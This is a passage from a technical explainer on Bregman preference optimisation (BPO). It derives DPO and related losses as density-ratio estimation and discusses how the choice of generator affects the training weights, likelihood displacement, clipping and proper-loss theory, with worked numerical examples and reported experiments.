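Sugiyama and colleagues show that several existing estimators minimise this expression with different generators. The table leaves out additive constants.

| Method | Generator h(R) | Expression to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | R log R − (1 + R) log(1 + R) | E_de log(1 + R) + E_nu log(1 + 1/R) |
| KLIEP | R log R − R | E_de R − E_nu log R |
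| LSIF | (R − 1)²/2 | ½ E_de R² − E_nu R |
| Basu's power divergence | (R^(1+λ) − R)/λ | E_de R^(1+λ) − (1 + 1/λ) E_nu R^λ |

Logistic regression estimates the ratio by training a classifier on the two pooled samples to tell which sample a point came from. If the samples are the same size and the classifier gives a point an 80% probability of coming from the numerator's sample, the estimated ratio at that point is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

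KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, multiplies the denominator density by R to get a model of the numerator density. It then minimises the KL divergence from the true numerator density to this model, subject to the model's total probability being one. LSIF, or least-squares importance fitting, minimises the squared error between R and ρ. Basu's power divergence connects the two methods, approaching KLIEP as λ goes to 0 and giving twice the LSIF expression at λ = 1.

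All four recover ρ given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, but otherwise the choice between them matters. Sugiyama and colleagues cite a proof that logistic regression has the lowest variance in large samples among a broad class of estimators, provided that its model is correctly specified. They expect the model to be misspecified in practice, and in that case they favour KLIEP. They also tested KLIEP and LSIF on artificial one-dimensional data, with 300 points from each distribution and up to 30% outliers in one of the samples. KLIEP was more accurate when there were few outliers, but its error grew rapidly as they became more common. LSIF's error grew more slowly, although its results varied more across 100 repetitions.

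Another difficulty is that, with finite samples, a very flexible model can raise R at the observed numerator points and leave it low everywhere else. Under KLIEP the term −log R then falls without bound, and under LSIF the term −R falls even faster. *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) states the same sample objective but requires h′ to be bounded over the permitted ratios, which gives the loss a lower bound.

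### The optimal policy as a ratio

To apply this to preferences, Kim and colleagues first describe DPO's optimal policy without a reward or a partition function. At the population optimum the policy's predicted choices match the annotators', so

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(u), with u computed from the optimal policy π_opt.

For a logistic function, the odds σ(u)/(1 − σ(u)) equal exp(u). Substituting the definition of the margin gives

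P(y_w beats y_l) / P(y_l beats y_w) = [ ( π_opt(y_w|x)/π_opt(y_l|x) ) / ( π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ]^β.

Raising both sides to the power 1/β and rearranging gives

π_opt(y_w|x)/π_opt(y_l|x) = π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) × [ P(y_w beats y_l) / P(y_l beats y_w) ]^(1/β).

The optimal policy's probability ratio for the two responses is therefore the reference model's ratio multiplied by the preference odds to the power 1/β. In the three-response example, with β = 1, the reference ratio of C to A is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and the odds that C beats A are e² ≈ 7.39, so the ratio of C to A in the KL optimum is 0.4 × e² ≈ 2.96.

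The exponent makes small values of β very powerful. The table shows the factor by which the optimal policy multiplies the reference ratio.

| Share preferring y_w | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 |
| 80% | 4 | 16 | 1,048,576 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 | 3.5 billion |

With β = 0.1, DPO's default, an 80% majority multiplies the ratio by 4¹⁰, about a million. If the reference model found the two responses equally likely, the optimal policy would almost never write the one that a fifth of annotators prefer. The estimate also has to be accurate, since a share of 82% instead of 80% would make the factor almost four times as large. Still, if y_w has 100 tokens and the probability of y_l stays fixed, a millionfold increase requires each token of y_w to become only about 15% more likely.

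Kim and colleagues then put the annotators' odds on one side and the policy's on the other, as odds that the dispreferred response wins:

R_data = P(y_l beats y_w) / P(y_w beats y_l),

R_θ = [ π_θ(y_l|x) π_ref(y_w|x) / ( π_θ(y_w|x) π_ref(y_l|x) ) ]^β = exp(−u).

For the pair with an 80% majority, the data ratio R_data is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The model ratio R_θ starts at 1, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, and training should bring it down to 0.25.

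### Removing the unknown data ratio

The Bregman divergence between the two ratios is

D_h(R_data, R_θ) = E[ h(R_data) − h(R_θ) − h′(R_θ)(R_data − R_θ) ],

where E averages over preference pairs as they occur in the data, with the winner first. No one can compute this directly, because a dataset records who won each comparison and not the probability of winning. The method for two samples would solve the problem, but preference data seem to offer only one sample.

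The second sample comes from swapping the two responses in every recorded comparison. Let p_de(a, b) be the probability that a recorded comparison has a as the winner and b as the loser, which is the probability that annotators see the pair times the probability that they choose a. Let p_nu(a, b) be the probability that they see the same pair and choose b. The probability of seeing the pair cancels in the ratio p_nu/p_de, which leaves R_data. Since p_nu(a, b) equals p_de(b, a), the swapped comparisons are a sample from the numerator.

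The term that contains the unknown ratio can now be rewritten. As before, multiplying by R_data changes the distribution over which the average runs:

E_de[ h′(R_θ(a, b)) R_data(a, b) ] = E_nu[ h′(R_θ(a, b)) ].

Drawing from p_nu means drawing a recorded comparison and reversing it, so

E_nu[ h′(R_θ(a, b)) ] = E_de[ h′(R_θ(b, a)) ].

Swapping the responses in the formula for R_θ turns the fraction upside down, so R_θ(b, a) = 1/R_θ(a, b). Dropping h(R_data), which the policy cannot affect, leaves the BPO loss:

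L_BPO = E[ h′(R_θ)R_θ − h(R_θ) − h′(1/R_θ) ].

The loss equals the original divergence up to a constant. It uses the same four log-probabilities as DPO, and Kim and colleagues' training algorithm differs from DPO's only in the line that calculates the loss. *BSO* (2026) has since applied the same ratio-matching framework to safety training, and *TokenRatio* (2026) has applied it to individual tokens.

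### DPO as the logistic case

For BPO the logistic generator needs a factor of one half:

h(R) = ½ [ R log R − (1 + R) log(1 + R) ].

Its derivative is

h′(R) = ½ [ log R − log(1 + R) ].

The first two terms of the loss are

h′(R)R − h(R) = ½ [ R log R − R log(1 + R) − R log R + (1 + R) log(1 + R) ] = ½ log(1 + R).

For the third term, replace R with 1/R:

h′(1/R) = ½ log( (1/R) / (1 + 1/R) ) = ½ log( 1/(1 + R) ) = −½ log(1 + R).

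Subtracting this from the first two terms gives log(1 + R). Since R_θ = exp(−u), the loss on a pair is log(1 + e^(−u)) = −log σ(u), which is the DPO loss. The factor of one half arises because BPO uses every comparison twice, once as recorded and once reversed, and each use contributes half of the total.

The KLIEP generator has h′(R) = log R, so the first two terms of the loss give R and the third gives log R. Their sum is R + log R, or e^(−u) − u in terms of the margin. For LSIF, Kim and colleagues use the generator (R − 1)², which gives R² − 2/R up to an additive constant. The general form for Basu's divergence is R^(1+λ) − (1 + 1/λ)R^(−λ). Kim and colleagues' variant, scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), multiplies this form by a constant.

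These losses have very different forms but are minimised at the same value of R. For the pair with an 80% majority, the average loss is 0.8 times the loss at R plus 0.2 times the loss at 1/R, because a fifth of the comparisons have the winner and loser reversed. The table gives this average at four values of exp(u) = 1/R.

| Generator | exp(u) = 1 | exp(u) = 2 | exp(u) = 4 | exp(u) = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
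| Logistic (DPO) | 0.693 | 0.544 | 0.500 | 0.534 |
| KLIEP | 1.000 | 0.384 | 0.168 | 0.452 |
| LSIF | −1.00 | −2.40 | −3.25 | −0.04 |

All three are lowest at exp(u) = 4. For KLIEP the average is 0.8 exp(−u) + 0.2 exp(u) − 0.6u. If s = exp(u), the derivative of this average with respect to u is (1 + s)(0.2s − 0.8)/s, which is zero only at s = 4.

The same calculation works for any generator. If y_w wins with probability p, the derivative of the average loss with respect to R is

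[ pR − (1 − p) ] × [ h″(R) + h″(1/R)/R³ ].

The second bracket is positive for any generator with positive curvature. The first is negative when R is below (1 − p)/p and positive when R is above it, so the loss falls until the model ratio reaches the data ratio and rises afterwards. The generator affects only how steeply the loss falls and rises.

The minimum loss also depends on the generator, so a KLIEP loss of 0.168 is no better than a DPO loss of 0.500. Each minimum equals −E[h(R_data)], apart from any constant left out of the loss. Sugiyama and colleagues show that minimising a Bregman loss for a ratio also estimates an f-divergence between the numerator and denominator distributions. For preferences, this divergence compares the recorded comparisons with their reversed copies, so it measures how much annotators agree.

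In the outlier experiment, LSIF was more robust than KLIEP because it gives less weight to points with a ratio below 1. This advantage does not carry over to BPO, where each comparison contributes at both R and 1/R, so whenever one contribution loses weight, the other gains it.

With a single recorded vote, the DPO loss approaches zero as the margin grows and R approaches zero, whereas R + log R and R² − 2/R fall without limit, much like the sample versions of KLIEP and LSIF.

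### Model ratios that do not invert

The derivation uses only one property of R_θ, that swapping the responses turns it into 1/R_θ, so any other model ratio with this property can replace it. Kim and colleagues use the exponential of the negated f-DPO margin as an example. With this ratio, the logistic generator gives f-DPO, and other generators give new losses with the same optimum as f-DPO.

They also apply BPO to SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length. If m is β times the difference between the two length-normalised log-probabilities, SimPO subtracts a target margin γ from m, so the model ratio is exp(γ − m). Swapping the responses changes the sign of m but not of γ, which gives exp(γ + m) instead of exp(m − γ), the reciprocal that the proof requires. The proof therefore doesn't apply unless γ is zero.

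The policy that minimises the loss then depends on the generator. For the 80% pair with γ = 1, the logistic loss is lowest at exp(m) ≈ 8.6 and the KLIEP loss at exp(m) ≈ 2.6. With γ = 0, both are lowest at 4. The BPO formula may still give a useful loss for SimPO despite this dependence.

### What the optimality theorem assumes

Kim and colleagues prove that, with sufficient model capacity, minimising D_h gives DPO's optimal policy for every h that is strictly convex and has a continuous second derivative. The theorem also requires the reference model and the optimal policy to give every response a positive probability, and every response to have some chance of being preferred to every other. If annotators were unanimous about a pair, R_data would be zero and no finite margin could match it. Kim and colleagues defend ruling this out by noting that the Bradley–Terry model never predicts a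 probability of exactly 0 or 1. The proof also needs data that cover every possible pair of responses.

It may be impossible for any policy to match all the data ratios, even with sufficient capacity. For any policy, the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C equals the ratio of A to C. The annotators' odds follow this rule only if the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Suppose they prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each 80% of the time. Under this rule, the first two preferences imply odds of 4 × 4 = 16 for A over C, but the observed odds are 4.

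No policy fits all three pairs, so the fitted policy is a compromise that depends on the generator. If the three pairs are equally common, DPO predicts that A beats C 87.5% of the time and KLIEP predicts 85.5%. With β = 0.1, this gap makes the ratio of A to C about five times as large under DPO's solution as under KLIEP's. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, object to the Bradley–Terry assumption for a related reason. They argue that methods relying on such a preference model are statistically inconsistent, so they may not converge to people's true preferences even as the amount of data grows.

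### Ratios over all pairs and over sampled pairs

The last step of the proof recovers the probabilities from their ratios. For any fixed response y₀, the ratios π(y)/π(y₀) over every y, including y₀ itself, sum to 1/π(y₀), because the probabilities sum to one. This sum gives π(y₀), and multiplying π(y₀) by each ratio gives the other probabilities. Kim and colleagues call this property completeness. In the three-response example, the optimal ratios to A are 1 for A, 1.63 for B and 2.96 for C. They sum to 5.59, so A has probability 1/5.59 = 0.18, B has 0.29 and C has 0.53.

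Only n − 1 comparisons are needed to recover the probabilities of n responses, provided that the comparisons link all the responses. For example, if A is compared with B and B with C, multiplying the two ratios gives the ratio of A to C. If the responses fall into two groups with no comparison between them, the data determine the ratios within each group but not how the total probability is divided between the groups.

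Real datasets often have only one comparison per prompt, so almost every possible response is never compared with another. The dialogue data in Kim and colleagues' experiments contain about 161,000 preferred responses.

Suppose annotators compare only A and C in the example, however many times. The data then fix the ratio of C to A at 2.96 but do not constrain B. Both the KL optimum and a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.01, 0.96 and 0.03 reach the lowest possible DPO loss, although the second policy nearly always produces the response that no one evaluated. The second policy scores about 0 on the KL-regularised objective, compared with 1.03 for the KL optimum and 0.70 for the untrained reference model, so a policy can minimise the DPO loss and still be worse than the model it started from.

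Changing the generator cannot rule out the second policy, because every BPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratios of the sampled pairs. The KL penalty cannot rule it out either, because although it was used to derive the formula for the margin, the loss has no separate term that keeps unlabelled responses near their reference probabilities. In practice, training starts at the reference model and moves in small steps, and the network uses the same parameters for all responses, so an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of similar text. Whether this is enough to avoid the second policy depends on the network and the data, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

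A supervised term such as log π(y_w) would differ between the two policies. When C is the preferred response, it is −0.64 for the first and −3.5 for the second. But adding it would move the optimum, because it rewards raising the probability of C even after the ratio of C to A matches the annotators' odds.

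## How the choice of generator changes training

All BPO losses lead to the same policy if every pair has unlimited votes. Real training often makes a single pass over data with one vote per pair, and stops before the loss reaches a minimum. Under these conditions, the generator h affects the result because it sets how much each pair contributes to an update.

### The weight on a pair

Write R for the model ratio R_θ = exp(−u). The BPO loss on a pair is h′(R)R − h(R) − h′(1/R), and its derivative with respect to R is

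h″(R)R + h″(1/R)/R².

Because R = exp(−u), a small increase in the margin changes R by −R times that increase. The derivative of the loss with respect to u is therefore −W(R), where

W(R) = R²h″(R) + h″(1/R)/R.

*BSO* gives the gradient in this form. The reference model is fixed, so a step of gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

β W(R) [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x) ],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The bracket depends on the model and the pair, but not on the generator. W(R) is positive for any generator with positive curvature, so on a single pair every generator pushes the same way, and h only sets how hard.

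For the logistic generator, h″(R) = 1/(2R(1 + R)). Each of the two terms of W(R) is then R/(2(1 + R)), so W(R) = R/(1 + R) = σ(−u), which is the DPO weight.

The gradient for a batch sums the contributions of many pairs, so its direction depends on the generator h. If one pair has margin 0 and another has margin 2, DPO gives the first about four times the weight of the second. Some other generators give the second pair more weight.

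Replacing R with 1/R in the formula gives W(1/R) = W(R)/R, so the weight at margin −u is e^u times the weight at margin u, whatever the generator. This is why the generators share an optimum. With an 80% majority and a margin of log 4, the minority votes are a quarter as common as the majority votes but have four times the weight, so the two sides cancel. A designer can choose the weights for positive margins, which then determine the weights for negative margins.

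### Scaled Basu's power divergence

Basu's power divergence, with generator (R^(1+λ) − R)/λ, has the weight

(1 + λ)(R^(1+λ) + R^(−λ)).

At the start of training R = 1, so every pair has weight 2(1 + λ), which is 2 for λ = 0 and 4 for λ = 1, compared with 0.5 for DPO. Changing λ therefore changes the overall size of the updates as well as the balance between pairs, and a learning rate tuned for DPO may be unsuitable.

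Kim and colleagues separate the two effects by dividing the generator by s(1 + λ). The result, SBA, has the weight

W(R) = (R^(1+λ) + R^(−λ))/s.

At R = 1 this weight equals 2/s for every λ, so s = 4 gives DPO's starting weight of 0.5. SimPO's model ratio starts near exp(γ) instead of 1, so Kim and colleagues adjust s to match the gradient at that value.

The parameter λ then controls only how the weight changes as the margin moves away from zero.

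| Margin u | DPO | SBA, λ = −0.5 | SBA, λ = 0 | SBA, λ = 1 | SBA, λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.94 | 2.33 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 1.85 | 2.76 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 5.02 | 9.15 |

DPO gives a pair little weight once the policy ranks it correctly by a wide margin. Under SBA, the weight levels off at 0.25 as the margin increases if λ = 0, and grows exponentially if λ is positive. At a margin of 3, SBA with λ = 1 gives a pair about 100 times the weight that DPO does.

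Kim and colleagues describe λ as controlling how much training prioritises confident pairs, those with R far below 1. They cite evidence that DPO is sensitive to data quality and that adjusting for confidence can help. But because W(R) and W(1/R) are linked, a large λ also increases the weight on preference labels that contradict the policy. At a margin of −3, the weight is about 101 for SBA with λ = 1, against 0.95 for DPO, so a mistaken label at that margin has a far stronger effect under SBA.

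Replacing λ with −1 − λ swaps the two terms of the weight and leaves their sum unchanged, so SBA with λ = −0.9 is the same method as SBA with λ = −0.1. The weights are smallest at the midpoint, λ = −0.5, where the loss is exp(−u/2). This is the exponential loss used in boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers.

### How performance varied with λ

Kim and colleagues tested different values of λ on the dialogue data with Pythia 2.8B, training for one epoch with β = 0.1. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the dataset's preferred responses on 100 test examples, judging each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. DPO won 48.5%. The table gives the win rates for the two versions of Basu's divergence.

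| λ | Original Basu | SBA |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 51.0% | Not reported |
| −0.5 | 49.0% | 48.0% |
| 0 | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 50.5% | 56.5% |
| 1.2 | Training failed | 57.0% |
| 1.5 | Training failed | 53.5% |
| 2 | Training failed | 47.0% |
| 3 | Training failed | 46.0% |

Performance with SBA peaks around λ = 1 and falls below DPO's at larger values. The variety of responses follows a similar pattern. Larger values of λ also spread the margins more widely, and Kim and colleagues suggest that this wider spread is one source of the improvement.

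With 100 examples, each win rate has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so the exact location of the peak is uncertain. Kim and colleagues' main result for SBA on this task, 57.0%, is the highest entry in the table, so it is a somewhat optimistic estimate.

The comparison between the columns is harder to interpret. At any given λ, the two losses differ only by a constant factor. RMSprop, the optimiser in this experiment, should largely cancel that factor because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Chance may therefore explain part of the six-point gap at λ = 1. The failures from λ = 1.2 upwards are stronger evidence for rescaling. Kim and colleagues attribute them to excessively large gradients.

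The best λ also depends on the model ratio. When Kim and colleagues combined SBA with the Jensen–Shannon version of f-DPO, the win rate was 55.0% at λ = 0 and λ = 0.5 and 48.5% at λ = 1, compared with 52.0% for the logistic generator. With KL(π_ref‖π) as the penalty, the win rate was 39.5% at λ = 0 and 31.5% at λ = 1, compared with 34.5% for the logistic generator. *BSO* reports a narrower useful range on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller model. Its results were best at λ = 0.2, declined slightly at 0.3 and 0.5, and collapsed at 0.6 and 1. This range may not apply to ordinary preference data, because the model ratio in *BSO* includes a safety term that can make R very large.

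Kim and colleagues used λ = −0.5 for summarisation and for the larger Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct models. This is the SBA setting closest to DPO, and it performed about as well as DPO on dialogue. Any improvement on summarisation or with the larger models therefore cannot come from the growing weights that accompanied the best dialogue result.

### One vote per pair

In terms of the margin, the SBA loss on a pair is

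exp(−(1 + λ)u) / (4(1 + λ)) − exp(λu) / (4λ),

or (exp(−u) − u)/4 when λ = 0. The first term vanishes as the margin grows. If λ lies between −1 and 0, the second is positive and also shrinks towards zero, so the loss has a lower bound. At λ = 0 the loss falls without limit in proportion to u, and for positive λ it falls exponentially.

This matters when each pair has only one vote, because there are then no minority votes to limit the margin. Under SBA with λ = 1, raising the margin of an already satisfied pair from 5 to 6 lowers the loss by about 64, while raising the margin of a wrongly ranked pair from −1 to 1 lowers it by only 1.5. Under DPO, the same changes lower the loss by 0.004 and 1.

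Under DPO, the margin of a one-vote pair also grows without limit, but more and more slowly. Suppose a pair's margin starts at zero and grows at a rate equal to its weight, unaffected by other pairs. The table shows the margin after 3, 10 and 100 units of training time.

| Time | DPO | SBA, λ = −0.5 | SBA, λ = 0 | SBA, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2.46 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 2.51 | 3.15 | Infinite |
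| 100 | 4.57 | 6.52 | 25.7 | Infinite |

With λ = 1 the margin becomes infinite after about 3.3 units. An actual run takes finite steps and uses each pair only once in a single epoch, so no pair's margin can diverge on its own. But pairs share parameters, so a change that widens the margins of many easy pairs can dominate a batch, even if it does little for the pairs that the policy still gets wrong.

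### Train-loss hacking

Ratio estimation has the same problem, because a flexible model can lower the sample loss by making R large only at the observed numerator points. Kato and Teshima call this train-loss hacking in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*. The fitted ratio can then be far too large even where the true ratio is moderate.

In BPO, the numerator sample is the set of recorded comparisons with winner and loser swapped. If each pair has one vote, the recorded data never contains both a comparison and its reverse. The two samples therefore do not overlap, even when a wider group of annotators would disagree, so the network can separate them without memorising anything unusual.

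A bounded loss, such as that of logistic regression, does not fully solve the problem. Kato and Teshima find that networks trained with one still tend towards the largest ratio they can output. Capping the output also fails, because the estimates then gather at the cap.

Their correction assumes that the true ratio never exceeds some known limit. They choose a constant C below 1 divided by that limit, which ensures that p_de − C p_nu is never negative. This lets them isolate a part of the loss that cannot be negative with unlimited data, although it can become negative in a finite sample. Whenever that happens, they replace it with zero. For LSIF, the corrected loss is

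max(0, ½ E_de R² − ½ C E_nu R²) − E_nu[ R − ½ C R² ].

If R becomes large only at the numerator points, the first part is zero and the second is lowest at R = 1/C, so the loss can no longer fall indefinitely. The correction worked well in outlier-detection experiments, even with a loose guess at the upper limit on R, but setting C far below 1 divided by the true limit could harm performance.

Applying the correction to preferences would require a limit on how strongly annotators can favour one response. If no majority exceeds 95%, no ratio exceeds 19. A network that could fit every one-vote pair separately would still tend to push the odds for each towards about 19 to 1, even where annotators would split 60 to 40. The correction stops the ratios from growing without limit, but estimating the actual split requires more votes or generalisation from similar pairs.

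Kim and colleagues use a simpler safeguard, clipping R to stabilise training, because they observed that BPO sometimes produced very large gradients when R became too small. The last column of the table gives the largest value of −log R that the clip allows. For the DPO ratio, −log R is the margin.

| Task or model | Model ratio | λ | Range allowed for R | Largest −log R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 1.2 for the best result | At least 0.01 | 4.6 |
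| Summarisation, GPT-J | DPO | −0.5 | At least 0.025 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | −0.5 | At least 0.003 | 5.8 |
| Mistral-7B | SimPO | −0.5, mixed with the logistic loss | 0.01 to 30 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SimPO | −0.5 | 0.01 to 100 | 4.6 |

An ordinary clip has zero gradient outside its range, so a pair stops contributing to the gradient once its margin passes the limit. This gives the loss a lower bound for any λ. With a limit of 0.01, clipping also leaves the optimum of a pair with many annotations unchanged unless the majority exceeds about 99%, because the gradient from minority votes still pulls the margin back when it passes the limit.

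For pairs with only one vote, the clip has the same weakness as the caps that Kato and Teshima tested. With λ = 1.2, the weight rises from 0.5 at the start to about 63 just before the limit, where DPO's weight is 0.01, and then drops to zero. Training therefore pushes easy pairs towards a margin of 4.6, which corresponds to 99% agreement, whatever the real level of agreement. The clip matters most for the dialogue experiment, since the loss is already bounded at λ = −0.5. The sample code in the paper's appendix computes the SBA loss without the clip, so anyone who copies it and uses a positive λ gets an unbounded loss.

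### Likelihood displacement

The margin can grow even as the preferred response y_w becomes less likely, a drop in probability that researchers call likelihood displacement. With β = 0.1, the margin rises by 2 if the log-probability of y_w rises by 10 and that of the rejected response y_l falls by 10, but also if they fall by 10 and 30 respectively. In the second case, y_w becomes about 22,000 times less likely, and the probability lost by both responses goes to other text, which annotators may never have seen.

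Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, explain when it happens. Let s_w and s_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the parameters. An update can give them separate weights, moving the parameters along d_w s_w − d_l s_l. For very small steps, the log-probabilities change at the rates

- preferred response: d_w ‖s_w‖² − d_l (s_w · s_l),
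- dispreferred response: d_w (s_w · s_l) − d_l ‖s_l‖².

Two answers to the same prompt often share words and structure, so their gradients tend to point in similar directions and s_w · s_l is usually positive. When it is positive, lowering the probability of y_l also lowers the probability of y_w.

Every BPO loss depends on the policy only through the margin, so d_w and d_l both equal βW(R). Suppose s_w has length 1, s_l has length 1.5, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, so s_w · s_l = 1.2. The log-probability of y_w then changes at a rate of (1 − 1.2)βW(R) = −0.2βW(R), and that of y_l at (1.2 − 2.25)βW(R) = −1.05βW(R). Both responses become less likely while the gap between them widens. Changing h alters the size of both rates but not their signs.

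The generator can still affect how far the preferred response's log-probability falls. If the gradients stayed as in the example, y_w would lose about 0.24 in log-probability for each unit the gap grew. With β = 0.1, it would lose 4.7 by the time the margin reached 2, and 10.8 by the time the margin reached the clip at 4.6. Generators that keep widening the gap on satisfied pairs therefore risk more displacement.

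The two weights in the BPO loss are always equal, as in DPO. BPO therefore does not belong among the "disentangled" methods, which act on the two responses separately, although Chen and colleagues place it there. The label suits methods that add one function of the preferred response's log-ratio to another function of the dispreferred response's log-ratio.

Some displacement is also correct. In the three-response example, annotators prefer B to A 73% of the time, but the optimal policy lowers B's probability from 0.30 to 0.29 because C is better than both. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the preferred response's probability is not always optimal, though they consider it a sensible aim after instruction fine-tuning.

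### Restoring the missing regulariser

Guo, Li and Chen approach the problem through the DPO loss itself. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call it likelihood underdetermination, because comparing two responses does not fix the probability of either. They split the loss into an optimiser, which uses the annotators' preferences, and a regulariser, which does not. If y₁ beats y₂ with probability p, and u is the margin of y₁ over y₂, the average DPO loss on the pair is

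−(p − ½)u + [ log(1 + e^u) − u/2 ].

The first term, the optimiser, is linear in u. Since u is a difference of log-ratios, this term separates into one signal for each response. The bracketed expression is the regulariser. Up to a constant, it is the KL divergence from an even split of votes to the split the policy predicts, and it is lowest when u = 0.

The regulariser needs no labels, so training can apply it to any response, as Guo and colleagues point out. Standard DPO applies it only to the labelled pairs, and they identify this restriction as the cause of underdetermination.

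In the earlier example with votes on only A and C, a policy with probabilities 0.01, 0.96 and 0.03 for A, B and C fits the votes as well as the KL optimum. With β = 1 and values shifted so that the minimum is zero, the regulariser for this policy is 1.85 for the pair of B and A and 0.88 for B and C, compared with 0.12 for each pair under the KL optimum. Adding these two terms would therefore favour the KL optimum over this policy. However, training would then treat an unlabelled pair as if annotators were evenly split on it, which can pull the policy away from their real preferences.

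Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO), a method from Guo and colleagues, approximates the full regulariser with a moderate amount of computation. Since PRO needs only a signal for each response, it can also train on single responses rated as good or bad or on a numerical scale. Guo and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed existing methods with pairwise, binary and scalar feedback.

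PRO's decomposition does not extend to the other BPO losses. For a general generator, the label-dependent part is linear in u only if W(R) + W(1/R) is constant. Because W(1/R) = W(R)/R, this requires W(R) to be proportional to R/(1 + R), which is the DPO weight. The label-free part exists for every generator, so it can still be applied to unlabelled pairs, but with generators other than DPO's, the preferences do not reduce to a separate signal for each response.

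### Different weights for the winner and the loser

Chen and colleagues instead change the weights d_w and d_l during training. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients and is positive, the probability of y_w does not fall and that of y_l does not rise as long as

ρ ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖ ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ (1/ρ) ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖.

They call this interval the disentanglement band. In the numerical example it runs from 1.2 to 1.875, so the BPO ratio of 1 lies below it. A ratio above the band makes both responses more likely. This often happened in their runs with contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), a method that adds a supervised term for the preferred response.

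Reward calibration, the proposed remedy, multiplies d_w by a factor c and divides d_l by c, without changing the value of the loss. This moves d_w/d_l to ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. In the example, c is √1.5 ≈ 1.22. The preferred response's log-probability then rises at 0.24βW(R) instead of falling at 0.2βW(R), and the dispreferred response's falls at 0.37βW(R) instead of 1.05βW(R). The margin still grows, but more slowly.

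Calibration preserves the optimum of a BPO loss if c is computed from each pair's own gradients. Swapping winner and loser then turns c into 1/c, so opposing votes still cancel when the policy matches the annotators' odds. In practice, Chen and colleagues estimate the gradient lengths from the network's last layers and smooth the ratios over training steps, because estimates from single pairs are noisy. Smoothing gives successive pairs nearly the same c. If that c is above 1, opposing votes no longer cancel at the old optimum, and the leftover update raises the probability of both responses, much as a supervised term would.

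The table shows average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics for models trained on a public preference dataset. The largest improvements came from runs that had gone wrong. Direct density ratio optimisation (DDRO), Higuchi and Suzuki's method, gives the two responses separate weights.

| Model and method | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 |
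| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 |
| Mistral-7B, DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimPO | 45.52 | 45.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DDRO | 45.25 | 45.20 |

Without calibration, the Mistral models trained with DPO and DDRO both scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, about the same as guessing. Calibration raised both to about 61%, level with the other methods, but hardly changed the runs that were already successful. DDRO's failure without calibration shows that separate weights do not guarantee stable training.

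On Pythia 2.8B, calibration raised DPO's ARC score from 34.0% to 37.1%, but its effects on some other benchmarks were mixed. In open-ended conversation, another language model chose the calibrated DPO model over the uncalibrated one in 70.6% of comparisons. Training Mistral-7B took slightly longer with calibration, about 11.4 hours instead of 11. Chen and colleagues did not include BPO in these experiments. BPO's two weights are equal for every generator, so calibration would apply to it exactly as it does to DPO.

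## Which losses share DPO's optimum: the theory of proper losses

Kim and colleagues prove that every BPO loss has the same population optimum as DPO. Conversely, any smooth loss on the margin that has DPO's optimum for all possible annotator preferences is a BPO loss. The argument comes from the theory of proper losses, which statisticians developed to judge probability forecasts.

### Savage's theorem

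Suppose an event has true probability p and a forecaster predicts q. The forecaster pays ℓ₁(q) if the event happens and ℓ₀(q) if it does not, so the expected loss is

L(p, q) = p ℓ₁(q) + (1 − p) ℓ₀(q).

The loss is proper if an honest forecast, q = p, always gives the lowest expected loss. It is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The table compares three losses for an event with a true probability of 80%.

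| Loss if the event happens, and if not | Forecast 80% | Forecast 90% | Forecast 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − q, q | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| (1 − q)², q² | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| −log q, −log(1 − q) | 0.500 | 0.545 | Infinite |

The first loss rewards exaggeration, so it is not proper. The squared and logarithmic losses are both strictly proper.

Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, use a theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage to connect proper losses with Bregman divergences. Let G(p) be the expected loss of an honest forecast. For a fixed forecast q, the expected loss L(p, q) is a straight line in p. This line touches the graph of G at p = q and, if the loss is proper, never goes below it. It is therefore a tangent, and G is concave. The excess loss from forecasting q instead of p is the gap between the tangent and the graph:

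L(p, q) − G(p) = B_φ(p, q), with φ = −G.

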